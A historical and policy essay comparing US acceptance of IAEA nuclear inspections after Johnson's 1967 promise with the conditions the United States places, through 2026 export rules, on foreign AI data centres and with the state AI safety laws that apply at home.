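American control over supplies may better explain why other governments accepted IAEA inspection. Between 1961 and 1963, officials in the Kennedy administration debated whether to persuade their partners to accept the IAEA or to use more coercive means. They generally chose persuasion, because many governments had misgivings about the agency. Persuasion and coercion were not always easy to tell apart. When Representative Price asked why Washington had been renewing Israel's agreement for only two or three years at a time, Seaborg explained that it had been trying to convince Israel to accept the IAEA. Washington granted a ten-year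 term once Israel accepted.

Price also mentioned Israeli press reports that the Americans had "pressured" the country. Thomas said the word was difficult to define, but that his side had made "a very firm case". By then the policy had become a condition for renewing agreements. Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Indonesia, which had voted against the rules in 1960, would have to transfer its inspections to renew its agreement.

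Six governments may have accepted IAEA inspection because they needed American fuel, and the timing of their transfers fits this explanation. On 2 June 1964 Johnson approved amendments to the supply agreements with Argentina, Greece, Iran, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam, according to correspondence listed by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. All six had completed transfers by April 1965. But a government that switched willingly might also have needed an amendment, so the dates do not show how reluctant any of them were.

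The pressure had limits, because an unhappy buyer could look for another seller. In April 1965 Washington was still urging its Western allies to jointly require IAEA inspection of all their reactor and fuel sales, according to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. The British and Canadian transfers came after that, so they may help explain why later buyers accepted inspection, but not why the first twelve did.

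The Soviet change of position also made resistance harder. In 1960 the Soviet Union spoke for countries that disliked inspection and offered them reactors without inspectors. After February 1964 those countries could no longer count on its vote. The change probably had more to do with West Germany than with Brookhaven. The U.S. Department of State history describes the Soviet Union as preoccupied with keeping nuclear weapons out of German hands, and in the speech in which he ignored Yankee, Tsarapkin accused German militarists of planning revenge. A government with that fear had good reason to want inspectors in other countries' reactors, though the history does not say that this was why it voted for the rules.

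Better rules also removed some specific objections. Extending the rules to large reactors met a condition India had set for Tarapur. The 1965 revision required the IAEA to consult a country before naming inspectors, which addressed Israel's fear of unfriendly inspectors. The revision also explained what "access at all times" meant. These changes could help explain the unanimous vote on the revision. They are less useful for explaining the twelve transfers, because the last was complete before the new text formally took effect, although governments knew it was coming.

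Many countries that depended on American reactors or fuel accepted IAEA inspection, but the United States could pressure them as well as set an example. It had little to offer countries with plants of their own except the example and a request, and by June 1966 only Britain had responded by offering a plant for inspection. If the example had been the main influence, more of these countries should have followed.

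The comparison is not quite fair to the American example, because the two groups faced different decisions. Thailand was only exchanging American inspectors for international ones, while Britain had to admit inspectors to a station that had none. Exchanging inspectors was a smaller step, and governments might have taken it more readily even without pressure. The American reactors could also have made the pressure easier to accept, since a partner could hardly complain that Washington refused to have the same inspectors at home. To show that the reactors had this effect, a historian would need a record of some partner's private deliberations in which the American inspections counted in favour of agreeing. The testimony to Congress contains only American accounts of what other governments thought.

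## The 1967 promise to open all civil plants, and how much was inspected

In 1967 American allies, chiefly West Germany, Italy and Japan, objected that the inspection system was discriminatory, a complaint India and the Soviet bloc had led in 1960. The United States and the Soviet Union were then drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and all other countries. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their civil plants, while the nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept any safeguards.

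Japan had so far accepted inspection mainly of what it bought abroad and what it made with those purchases. Under the treaty, inspectors would also visit plants that Japanese engineers had designed, some of which might compete with American ones for customers.

### Trade secrets and the French problem

The allies feared that inspection would put them at a commercial disadvantage by burdening their nuclear industries and exposing their trade secrets while competitors escaped it. *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, which von Baeckmann wrote in 1988 as an adviser to the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, lists their worries as extra cost, industrial espionage and the exposure of confidential contracts. An inspector who audits a fuel factory learns how much uranium goes in, how much comes out as finished fuel and how much the process wastes. A competitor would like to know the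 amount wasted because it shows how efficient the factory is.

In November 1967 Herbert Scoville of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency took a team of experts to Japan. According to the detailed volume of the agency's history, which the U.S. Department of State (2018) released in full, the Japanese said that they had no intention of acquiring nuclear weapons, but that they could not accept a treaty that obstructed their research and that their industry worried about spies. Scoville replied that the American experience of IAEA inspection had been quite satisfactory and that American industry would not object if the inspections became general.

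This is a rare record of an American official using the early inspections to persuade a doubtful government in private. The argument was fair for reactors. Inspectors had worked at five American reactors and, for eight weeks, at the West Valley reprocessing plant, but they had not inspected an American plant that enriched uranium or made fuel, where many of the secrets were.

Europeans also feared competition from France, which had nuclear weapons and did not intend to sign the treaty. France belonged to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which had its own inspectors, along with West Germany, Italy and three smaller countries. If the IAEA inspected the other five members, French companies would escape IAEA inspection, and an American offer to open American plants could not change that. Roberto Gaja of the Italian foreign ministry predicted that nuclear investment would move to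 France, though an American official doubted it. The West Germans feared that Euratom might break up and leave France free of any controls.

Not all of these objections were about trade. According to the summary volume of the U.S. State Department's history, some members of the West German government apparently hoped to use the inspection issue to defeat the treaty. Officials at the arms control agency thought that the allies' main difficulties were with the treaty's first two articles, which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons. A government reluctant to give up the option of building a bomb might find it easier to complain about industrial espionage.

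The most direct remedy would have been for the treaty to require the same inspections of everyone. Sweden proposed that the nuclear powers gradually accept safeguards on their peaceful activities, and India wanted international controls on all parties. The American and Soviet chairmen of the talks shelved the Swedish amendment and found the Indian demand unacceptable. The Soviet Union refused to have inspectors on its territory, and American officials thought they would lose the treaty if they insisted. They decided to promise inspections voluntarily instead, and asked the British to join them.

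### Johnson's promise

President Johnson announced the promise on 2 December 1967, the 25th anniversary of the first sustained nuclear chain reaction. He said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would permit the IAEA to inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Two days later Fred Mulley, Britain's disarmament minister, made a similar offer in the House of Commons, with exceptions only for national security.

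The promise was far larger than the Yankee offer. A New Zealand newspaper report, Press' *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), said it covered more than 80 reactors and left out only six, all in military establishments. (The six cannot have included the Navy's submarine reactors, of which there were dozens.) According to the report, Washington officials called this the first public American offer of its kind, but the United States had made one seven years earlier. The report also described diplomats as surprised, though the ambassadors to NATO had been discussing the coming offer since at least September.

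Unlike the Yankee offer, Johnson's promise would take effect only after other countries had accepted inspection under the treaty. He left it to the American government to decide which activities had direct national security significance. He promised only to permit inspection, and did not say how many plants the inspectors would visit or who would pay them.

A West German manufacturer could therefore understand Johnson in two ways. He might have meant that American competitors would carry the same burden, which would require inspectors at most American plants. Or he might have meant that the United States, by accepting inspection at all, was showing that the burden was too small to worry about. Inspecting a few plants would be enough to show that, if competitors cared about those plants.

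### Which governments did it move?

The clearest case is Canada, which had objected to a treaty under which only some members would be inspected. At a NATO meeting on 13 September 1967, its representative said that Canada would reconsider if the United States and Britain publicly promised to accept safeguards on their own peaceful activities. According to the summary volume, Canada dropped its objection because of the coming offer. This is better evidence than public praise, since the Canadians stated this condition in private, before the announcement. They also gave way because they had concluded that the Soviet Union would never accept inspection, so holding out for full equality was pointless.

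West Germany and Italy are harder to judge. At the September meeting, the West German ambassador, Wilhelm Grewe, said that the planned offer made the American draft of the treaty less discriminatory. President Saragat of Italy welcomed the promise immediately after Johnson's speech. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called it "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls".

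But when NATO met again on 6 December, neither government had moved far. The Americans had asked their allies to choose between three drafts of the article on safeguards. West Germany would accept only one and also wanted political assurances, including that safeguards would be reciprocal and non-discriminatory. Italy had reservations about all three. According to the summary volume, the allies welcomed the American and British announcements, but these "did not produce an agreed position".

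West Germany's coalition government took only four days to change its policy. Chancellor Kiesinger then sent Johnson a cordial letter about the promise, and later told the American ambassador that the letter superseded a West German memorandum of 21 November. This mattered because American officials had read the memorandum as an attempt to keep IAEA inspectors out of the Euratom countries altogether. The letter also thanked Johnson for changing his position on how long the treaty would last, so it is impossible to tell whether that change or the promise did more to shift West German policy.

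The deadlock over the drafts ended in January 1968, when the Soviet delegation accepted the version that West Germany preferred in return for a public American statement about what it meant. By then, State Department officials had proposed recommending safeguards instead of requiring them. The arms control agency refused, partly because the President had just made a public offer. That offer may therefore have helped to keep safeguards in the treaty by making it embarrassing for Washington to drop them.

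A State Department telegram (1969) records that West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 28 November 1969. Its ambassador delivered a statement and a detailed note, which IALANA, a lawyers' group opposed to nuclear arms, has put online as *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020). The note opens with the understanding that the treaty would apply to West Germany in the same way as to the other parties. Von Baeckmann cites paragraph 18 of the declaration West Germany made in connection with its signature as an example of how inspection in nuclear-weapon states had contributed to the acceptance of inspection elsewhere.

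The declaration is good evidence that the promise was useful to the West German government, but weaker evidence that the promise was decisive, because a government defending a disputed treaty at home has a strong reason to list the concessions it has won. Brandt had also become chancellor the month before, and his party had always favoured the treaty.

Another condition probably mattered more. A telegram from the US Embassy Bonn (1969) shows that West Germany made ratification depend on the outcome of talks between Euratom and the IAEA. Tsuzaki (2014), in *West Germany's Diplomatic Actions to Bring forward the Conclusion of the IAEA-EURATOM*, calls their 1973 agreement an essential precondition. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1974, more than six years before the American agreement took effect, so any American influence on that decision came from a promise not yet carried out.

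Japan also welcomed the promise, but it was not entirely satisfied and wanted a general review of IAEA safeguards, which it got. In 1970 and 1971 the IAEA wrote a new standard agreement for the treaty, which addressed the fear of espionage more directly than any inspection in America could. Inspectors had to ask for as little information as possible and concentrate on a few strategic points where they could measure the flow of nuclear material. If a design was particularly sensitive, they had to be prepared to study it on the country's premises instead of taking a copy to Vienna.

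In its account of the American agreement, *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls the two offers "instrumental" in winning over the industrial countries, relying on public statements by West Germany, Japan and others. The private record supports a more modest claim. The promise met Canada's condition and gave Brandt an argument, but the arrangement with Euratom and the less intrusive rules removed difficulties that the promise could not.

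### From a promise to an agreement

When the treaty took effect in March 1970, nearly 50 governments joined an IAEA committee to work out the new agreements, and they soon asked what Johnson's promise would cost. The United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the countries without nuclear weapons combined. Inspecting every American and British plant would double the IAEA's safeguards budget, and the agency's members would have to pay for it.

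A group of countries led by Australia proposed a compromise in which the IAEA would fully inspect only those American and British plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition, and could do less at the rest. Italy, Japan and West Germany, which had complained most about commercial disadvantage, endorsed the idea. They wanted inspectors in the plants whose products competed with their own, but had little interest in paying for visits to an old American reactor of a familiar type. According to von Baeckmann, the suggestion at the time was to use a fifth to a third of the effort that full inspection would require.

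The United States signed its agreement with the IAEA, known by its document number INFCIRC/288, on 18 November 1977. The Senate approved it unanimously in July 1980, and it took effect on 9 December, thirteen years after Johnson's speech. It works as follows:

1. The United States gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear plants, leaving out those associated with activities of direct national security significance.
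2. The IAEA chooses the plants on the list where it wants to apply full safeguards, including routine inspections.
3. Inspectors use the same procedures at those plants as at similar ones in countries without nuclear weapons.
4. The IAEA can ask any of the other plants for design information, accounts and reports, and can check the design information on the spot.
5. The United States can take a plant off the list, or withdraw material from an inspected plant, by notifying the IAEA.

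The fourth step comes from a protocol to the agreement. Australia and several other countries had wanted every eligible plant to carry some of the burden, even if inspectors rarely came. The IAEA worried that reports from so many plants would overwhelm its staff, so the protocol let the agency decide how many to ask for them.

The agreement let the IAEA choose which plants to inspect, whereas in the 1960s the United States had picked the reactors itself. The agency had the right to inspect any plant on the list but no duty to inspect any of them. It also had to take account of the American government's obligation to avoid discriminating between American companies in a similar position. This rule shows that American companies worried about commercial disadvantage too. If inspectors stayed at one fuel factory for years, its owner could complain that a competitor's factory was not being inspected.

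The terms for withdrawing material were looser than in the 1964 agreement, which had required an equal substitute and banned military use. To move plutonium from an inspected plant to a weapons plant, the government now only has to notify the IAEA in advance. Safeguards end when the material leaves, and the agreement does not limit its use. In exceptional circumstances, the government can remove a whole plant from the list without advance notice.

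The agreement suspended the United States' inspection obligations under other agreements, but the material under safeguards always had to be at least equal in amount and composition to what those agreements would have covered. In August 1981, for example, the IAEA selected a disused government research reactor because the plutonium stored there satisfied an existing obligation to keep two kilograms under inspection.

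Inspectors in Japan therefore had to establish that nobody had diverted material to weapons, while inspectors in the United States had to establish that nobody had withdrawn it except as the agreement allowed, which included withdrawal for weapons. The preamble states that the purpose was to show countries without nuclear weapons that accepting safeguards would not harm them commercially, and that the IAEA should not spend more than that purpose required. The negotiators had thus settled that, under Johnson's promise, American industry would show that the burden of safeguards was tolerable, but most of the industry would not have to bear it.

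### Three plants out of two hundred

In December 1980 the United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 plants. Early the next year the agency chose three of them for full safeguards: two commercial power reactors and a reactor fuel factory. In 1982 it asked two more fuel factories for accounts and reports under the protocol.

Until 1988, the IAEA selected a different fuel factory and two different power reactors about every two years. There were only a few fuel factories, so by the end of 1984 every American company that made fuel for power reactors had been inspected or had at least done the paperwork. But the United States had about a hundred power reactors by the late 1980s, and inspecting them all at that rate would have taken about a century.

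The best test of the promise was a gas centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, that never went into commercial operation. The government listed it as eligible for inspection in July 1983, and the IAEA selected it a month later. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. West Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Japan were developing the same technology, so the plant was the kind of competitor the Australian proposal was about. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls without notice, but only a limited number of times. The inspections ended in July 1985, after the government cancelled the project.

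The other nuclear-weapon states had meanwhile made voluntary offers, agreeing to IAEA safeguards that no treaty obliged them to accept. The Soviet agreement took effect 21 years after Fisher had urged Moscow to follow the Yankee example. Von Baeckmann's article compares the first four agreements and lists the plants that the IAEA inspected in 1986.

| Country | Agreement in force | What the IAEA may inspect | The IAEA's position | Plants inspected in 1986 |
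|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | August 1978 | Everything without direct national security significance | Right and duty to ensure that safeguards apply | Centrifuge enrichment plant, spent-fuel pond, plutonium store |
| United States | December 1980 | Everything without direct national security significance | Right only | Fuel factory, two power reactors |
| France | September 1981 | Material that France designates | Right and duty to ensure that safeguards apply | Spent-fuel pond at a reprocessing plant |
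| Soviet Union | June 1985 | Listed power stations and research reactors | Right only | Power reactor, research reactor |

Inspectors spent about 900 working days at these nine plants in 1986, compared with about 7,400 in countries without nuclear weapons. The four most heavily armed countries in the world received about 11 per cent of the inspection days. If the estimate from the early 1970s still held, full inspection in the United States and Britain alone would have taken roughly another 7,400 days. The lowest level originally suggested was a fifth of that, or almost 1,500 days. The estimate was old by 1986, but von Baeckmann confirms that the IAEA never reached the suggested level.

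Even fewer days went to showing that inspection did no commercial harm. Much of the effort in the nuclear-weapon states went to plants that the IAEA had selected because of obligations under other agreements. The remaining visits did have technical value. At the British centrifuge plant, inspectors developed a yes-or-no test for whether the gas in a pipe contained highly enriched uranium. They could use it at plants in other countries without learning much else about them.

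From 1993 the American inspections were also meant to show that the United States was dismantling weapons permanently. President Clinton announced that the country would place nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under safeguards. Inspectors began checking highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford.

The programme was meant to reassure foreign companies about commercial disadvantage, but by June 2012 the only American site under routine inspection was a government vault for surplus plutonium at Savannah River, South Carolina. About 265 plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civil nuclear plants, were on the eligible list. Four of them were sending the IAEA their accounts, according to NRC's *International Safeguards*, and inspectors were visiting none.

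The United States had by then accepted a second set of rules, the Additional Protocol, which took effect in January 2009. The IAEA had drafted it for all countries after inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991. It requires countries to report on activities such as research, uranium mining and the manufacture of nuclear equipment, and it allows inspectors to visit at short notice to check those reports. The United States accepted the standard text with an exclusion for national security and again said that other countries would suffer no commercial disadvantage. An NRC employee now accompanies the inspectors on every visit to a licensed plant, whereas the Argentine inspector had spent a morning at Yankee alone.

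In 2024 the IAEA still applied safeguards in all five nuclear-weapon states, including China, but only at "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency concluded that the nuclear material at those facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the countries' agreements allowed.

### Cost and the value of one more plant

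In *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), Hibbs, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the numbers stayed so low because inspections cost money and inspecting one more plant in a nuclear-weapon state is usually worth little or nothing. If a country already has thousands of kilograms of uninspected plutonium, it hardly matters whether the plutonium from one power station stays in civil use.

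Inspections would be much more valuable if they covered everything, because inspectors could then show that no material was passing from civil plants to military ones. If the nuclear-weapon states also agreed to stop making material for weapons, inspectors could check that they had stopped. Inspecting the first few plants therefore achieves little, and most of the benefit comes from adding the last ones. This makes it hard to reach full coverage by adding a few plants a year, because no single addition seems worth the expense.

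Hibbs gives several estimates of what full inspection would require. After Clinton proposed in 1993 to ban the production of weapons material, the IAEA calculated that inspecting all civil nuclear activities in the five nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that covering about 875 locations in those five countries and in India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 inspection days a year, when the IAEA needed 8,200 for all its existing inspections. By 2013 officials in Vienna were guessing that checking a production ban would cost three times the safeguards budget, or perhaps more than $300 million a year.

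These figures explain the IAEA's hesitation better than that of the United States. A government that spent billions of dollars a year on nuclear weapons could have paid for inspectors at its own power stations if it had wanted them there. It did pay when it had a reason to, as when it asked the IAEA to check that it was diluting highly enriched uranium for use as ordinary fuel. While Mohamed ElBaradei led the agency, from 1997 to 2009, its policy was to add inspections in nuclear-weapon states only for a specific benefit or if a member would pay. At the IAEA's Board in June 2013, one governor warned that such payments put the agency's impartiality and independence at risk.

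Von Baeckmann had judged the arrangement more favourably. He conceded that inspection in nuclear-weapon states did not directly stop the spread of weapons, that it covered a small fraction of their material, and that they could withdraw even that material simply by giving notice. But he had "no doubt" that it had contributed significantly to other countries' acceptance of safeguards. He worked for the agency that carried out the inspections, and his example, West Germany's declaration of 1969, came almost nine years before the first of these agreements took effect.

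His view and Hibbs's are compatible if the promise did most of the persuading and the inspections did little. Von Baeckmann's own article supports this reading. He writes that the extension of safeguards to all peaceful activities in countries without nuclear weapons had stagnated over the previous ten years, while the IAEA was inspecting plants in Britain, the United States and France. The comparison is a little unfair, since the countries still outside the system by then were the hardest to persuade. But it suggests that once the industrial countries had joined the treaty, inspecting more American power reactors would not persuade anyone else.

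### Equal rules, unequal inspection

The 1977 agreement required inspectors to treat an American plant like a similar one in a country without nuclear weapons, which addressed the old complaint about unequal procedure as far as written terms could.

The result was mixed on commercial disadvantage. By 1984 the IAEA had inspected each of the American fuel companies in turn, so a West German competitor could no longer say that they escaped inspection entirely. But France did not admit IAEA inspectors under its own offer until 1981, and then only to check material that France had designated. Outsiders also had trouble finding out how the American companies had fared, because the IAEA could publish summaries only if its Board decided to and the United States agreed.

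Coverage remained unequal even after Johnson made nearly every civil plant in the United States eligible for inspection. Critics could no longer point to scores of reactors outside the system, as Zhmudsky had done in 1960, but they could point out how few eligible plants were inspected. The United States had inspectors at three of more than 200 plants, while countries without nuclear weapons had safeguards on all the material their agreements covered. Choice also remained unequal, because the IAEA could now choose the plants but the United States could still withdraw them.

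Governments kept raising the matter for decades. In 2010 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called by consensus for wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states, "in the most economic and practical way possible". At the June 2013 Board meeting, a governor cited this call and asked those states to offer more of their enrichment and reprocessing plants for inspection.

The promise did least for countries that objected to the treaty's division between states with and without nuclear weapons. Romania, the only communist country in the Geneva talks to raise serious objections, sent its deputy foreign minister to Washington in March 1968 to ask, among other things, for effective controls on both groups. American officials told him that they had reduced the discrimination by offering to open their civil plants to inspection, but conceded that Romania would be no safer even if the Soviet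 Union did the same.

American diplomats also used the promise in India. In February 1968 they told the Indian government that the promise should meet the fear of commercial discrimination, and in April they repeated this to a senior foreign ministry official. But Vikram Sarabhai, who had succeeded Bhabha as head of India's atomic energy programme, had a different objection. He told the American ambassador that the treaty was discriminatory because it did nothing to stop the nuclear powers from adding to their striking power, while it denied India and others the full use of nuclear technology. On 18 April a committee of the Indian cabinet decided not to sign. Hibbs found 45 years later that most countries without nuclear weapons still cared far more about disarmament than about how many civil plants the IAEA inspected in nuclear-armed countries.

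## What the United States asks of AI data centres abroad and accepts at home

An American president who wanted to repeat Johnson's 1967 promise for AI data centres would have to name something the United States asks of other countries and could also accept at home. Johnson could point to the IAEA's inspection rules, but no international agency inspects AI compute. The conditions on foreign data centres come from American export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces the rules, much as American officials ran the bilateral safeguards of the 1950s.

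### Licences and customers

The basic condition is a licence, which companies have needed since 19 November 2026 to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS added these five countries because of the risk of diversion, which in the chip trade usually means that the chips, or the use of them, end up with a Chinese company. The same rule restored licence requirements for older groups of restricted countries, which include China.

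A Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement applies to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, wherever the firm is located. But if a qualifying buyer in one of the five countries has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, the exporter only has to report the transaction. Two similar data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor can face different rules because one has an American owner.

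The November rule also restricts whom a foreign data centre may serve. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on the same chip in Malaysia. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the new rule was meant to close that route. Suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

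The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score on this measure is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip introduced in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, for a score of about 15,800. About 760 H100s would therefore reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast, so about 330 would be enough. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, and an operator could reach the threshold by renting a small fraction of one centre's chips to Chinese customers.

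Sites networked to share work count as one. The restriction also continues after delivery, so an operator may need a licence if it takes on such customers later. Operators already serving them above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Japan's 1963 agreement similarly continued to apply to American fuel in any plant that used it, but it let Japan sell the electricity to anyone.

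### Security, visits and location

BIS attaches other conditions to particular programmes and destinations. In 2024 it created an authorisation that let foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they took certain security measures. The authorisation extended an older programme whose members had to agree to visits by American officials. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 reworked the scheme as part of a worldwide licensing system. BIS rescinded most of that rule in November 2026, and operators will have to check how much of the scheme is left.

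The conditions on sales to China are more specific. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. The Federal Register text (2026) requires the exporter to certify that the Chinese buyer has sufficient security procedures and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips' performance. The rule also caps sales volume and requires screening of customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. To protect American buyers from shortages, it requires the exporter to certify that the United States has enough of the chips and that making more for China will not take up factory capacity needed for American customers.

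Neither law firm lists location verification among the November rule's main changes. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring exported chips to have some means of confirming their location. Wen (2026) reported in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that American lawmakers were trying to add several controls to the annual defence bill, so more may follow.

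### The United Arab Emirates

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed in May 2025 to co-operate on AI. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an Emirati AI company. The published terms came fourteen months later in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), and they contain no such quota. The rule keeps the licence requirement for AI chips but exempts these recipients:

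- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and Core42, a related Emirati company.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries.

The US rule widened the exceptions to the licence requirement for advanced computing hardware in the UAE but left the requirement itself in place, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). Some newspapers wrongly reported that the hardware no longer needed a licence.

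The exemption for the armed forces is the sharpest difference from nuclear safeguards. Every American agreement with the IAEA in the 1960s banned military use of the inspected reactors, except for some research, whereas the UAE rule names the Ministry of Defence as an approved recipient of AI chips. American officials evidently do not mind military use by a friendly government, as long as the chips do not reach unauthorised users.

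G42 and Core42 have a temporary exemption that expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep it. The nuclear agreements contained no similar requirement. Japan had to accept inspectors, but its power companies did not have to become American. Other firms in the UAE can also apply for approval, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

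Approval does not override BIS's separate restrictions on particular uses and customers. The November rule on remote access is one of them, so G42 would probably lose its exemption for chips it meant to use for Chinese customers above the threshold.

The published terms are much clearer about who may have chips than about how anyone will check on them. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive American goods. Officers in such posts visit buyers to check that goods are where they should be, but the rule sets no number of visits and gives no right to inspect a data centre at any particular time. The 1962 agreement specified how many routine visits inspectors could make to Piqua. The UAE rule also sets no security standard for data centres and requires no location check. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export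 Control Status* (2026), BIS cited the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive technology as one reason for the change, but the rule does not spell those commitments out. They may be detailed in the 2025 framework or in the companies' own undertakings, but an outsider cannot compare them with anything in the United States.

### Rules for American data centres and developers

A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia is not exported, so the export conditions do not apply to it. The rule on Chinese customers also seems to exclude domestic sales, since it covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and Wiley describes its target as foreign data centres. If so, a Chinese company could rent a thousand H100s in Virginia, unless sanctions or another restriction applied to it, while an operator in Johor would need a licence to obtain the chips to serve the same company.

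The federal government has considered similar requirements at home. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 requiring companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters of chips. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

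Three states have passed safety laws covering the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their models. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's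 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These duties fall on developers, so a company that owns a data centre and rents out its chips has no such duties unless it also develops such models. The Illinois auditors will be the nearest American equivalent to inspectors, but their job will be to examine a developer's safety practices, not to count chips or find out who is using them.

No foreign government or international body has a right to enter an American data centre to check what its chips are doing. The European Union has the most relevant powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from American companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and can evaluate the models, with access to their source code if necessary. These powers cover products on the European market and do not allow the Commission to inspect data centres in the United States.

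| Condition | Foreign data centres using American chips | American data centres and developers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to obtain chips | Licence in restricted countries, with exemptions for some buyers | None for domestic sales |
| Limits on customers | Licence needed to serve Chinese companies above the threshold | None in the export rule |
| Security | Required for sales to China; no standard in the UAE rule | No data-centre standard in the state laws |
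| Reporting | Exporters report exempt sales to American-owned buyers in the five countries | Developers report serious safety incidents |
| On-site checks | American officials may visit under some programmes | Independent audits of developers in Illinois from 2028 |
| Location verification | None in the UAE rule | None |
| Safety of models | Not a condition of the UAE rule | Published safety frameworks |
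| Foreign or international inspection | American officials only | None |

Export conditions mainly guard against the diversion of chips, so an Emirati company could train a dangerous model on approved chips without breaking the UAE rule. The state laws deal with what a model might do once built, and a California developer could follow its safety framework without telling anyone where its chips are. The United States therefore cannot offer the state laws as proof that it accepts at home what it demands abroad. It also could not copy every export condition, since a licence meant to keep chips out of China has little purpose for a domestic buyer. Customer checks, security standards, reports on large clusters and visits would make sense both at home and abroad.

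### What recipient governments have complained about

There are few complaints of a double standard. Malaysian officials objected to parts of the November rule, but none has asked the United States to accept the same conditions at home in remarks reported since then. The closest parallels to the five complaints from the nuclear debate are mostly about business and differences between buyers.

Commercial disadvantage is the most common objection. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees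 to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports him saying that, under the American condition, chips made by American companies in Malaysia could go only to the United States. This does not match the law firms' accounts of the November rule, which is about supplying data centres, so he may have been describing a separate demand in the trade talks. Within days he told two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the impact, because tens of thousands of jobs could be affected, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

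Brazil's government also began by studying the rule's effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The rule could affect the government's own purchase of a supercomputer.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had a more practical grievance. He told parliament that his officials had no proper records of who was buying the chips: "How do they expect us to enforce if we don't even know". He had asked Washington for a list, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). This comes closest to a complaint about unequal procedure, but he wanted information and did not ask for the same rules in both countries. The exemption for American-owned data centres would be a better basis for that complaint, because it treats the same kind of facility differently depending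 on who owns it. Neither Anwar nor Johari raised the exemption in these remarks.

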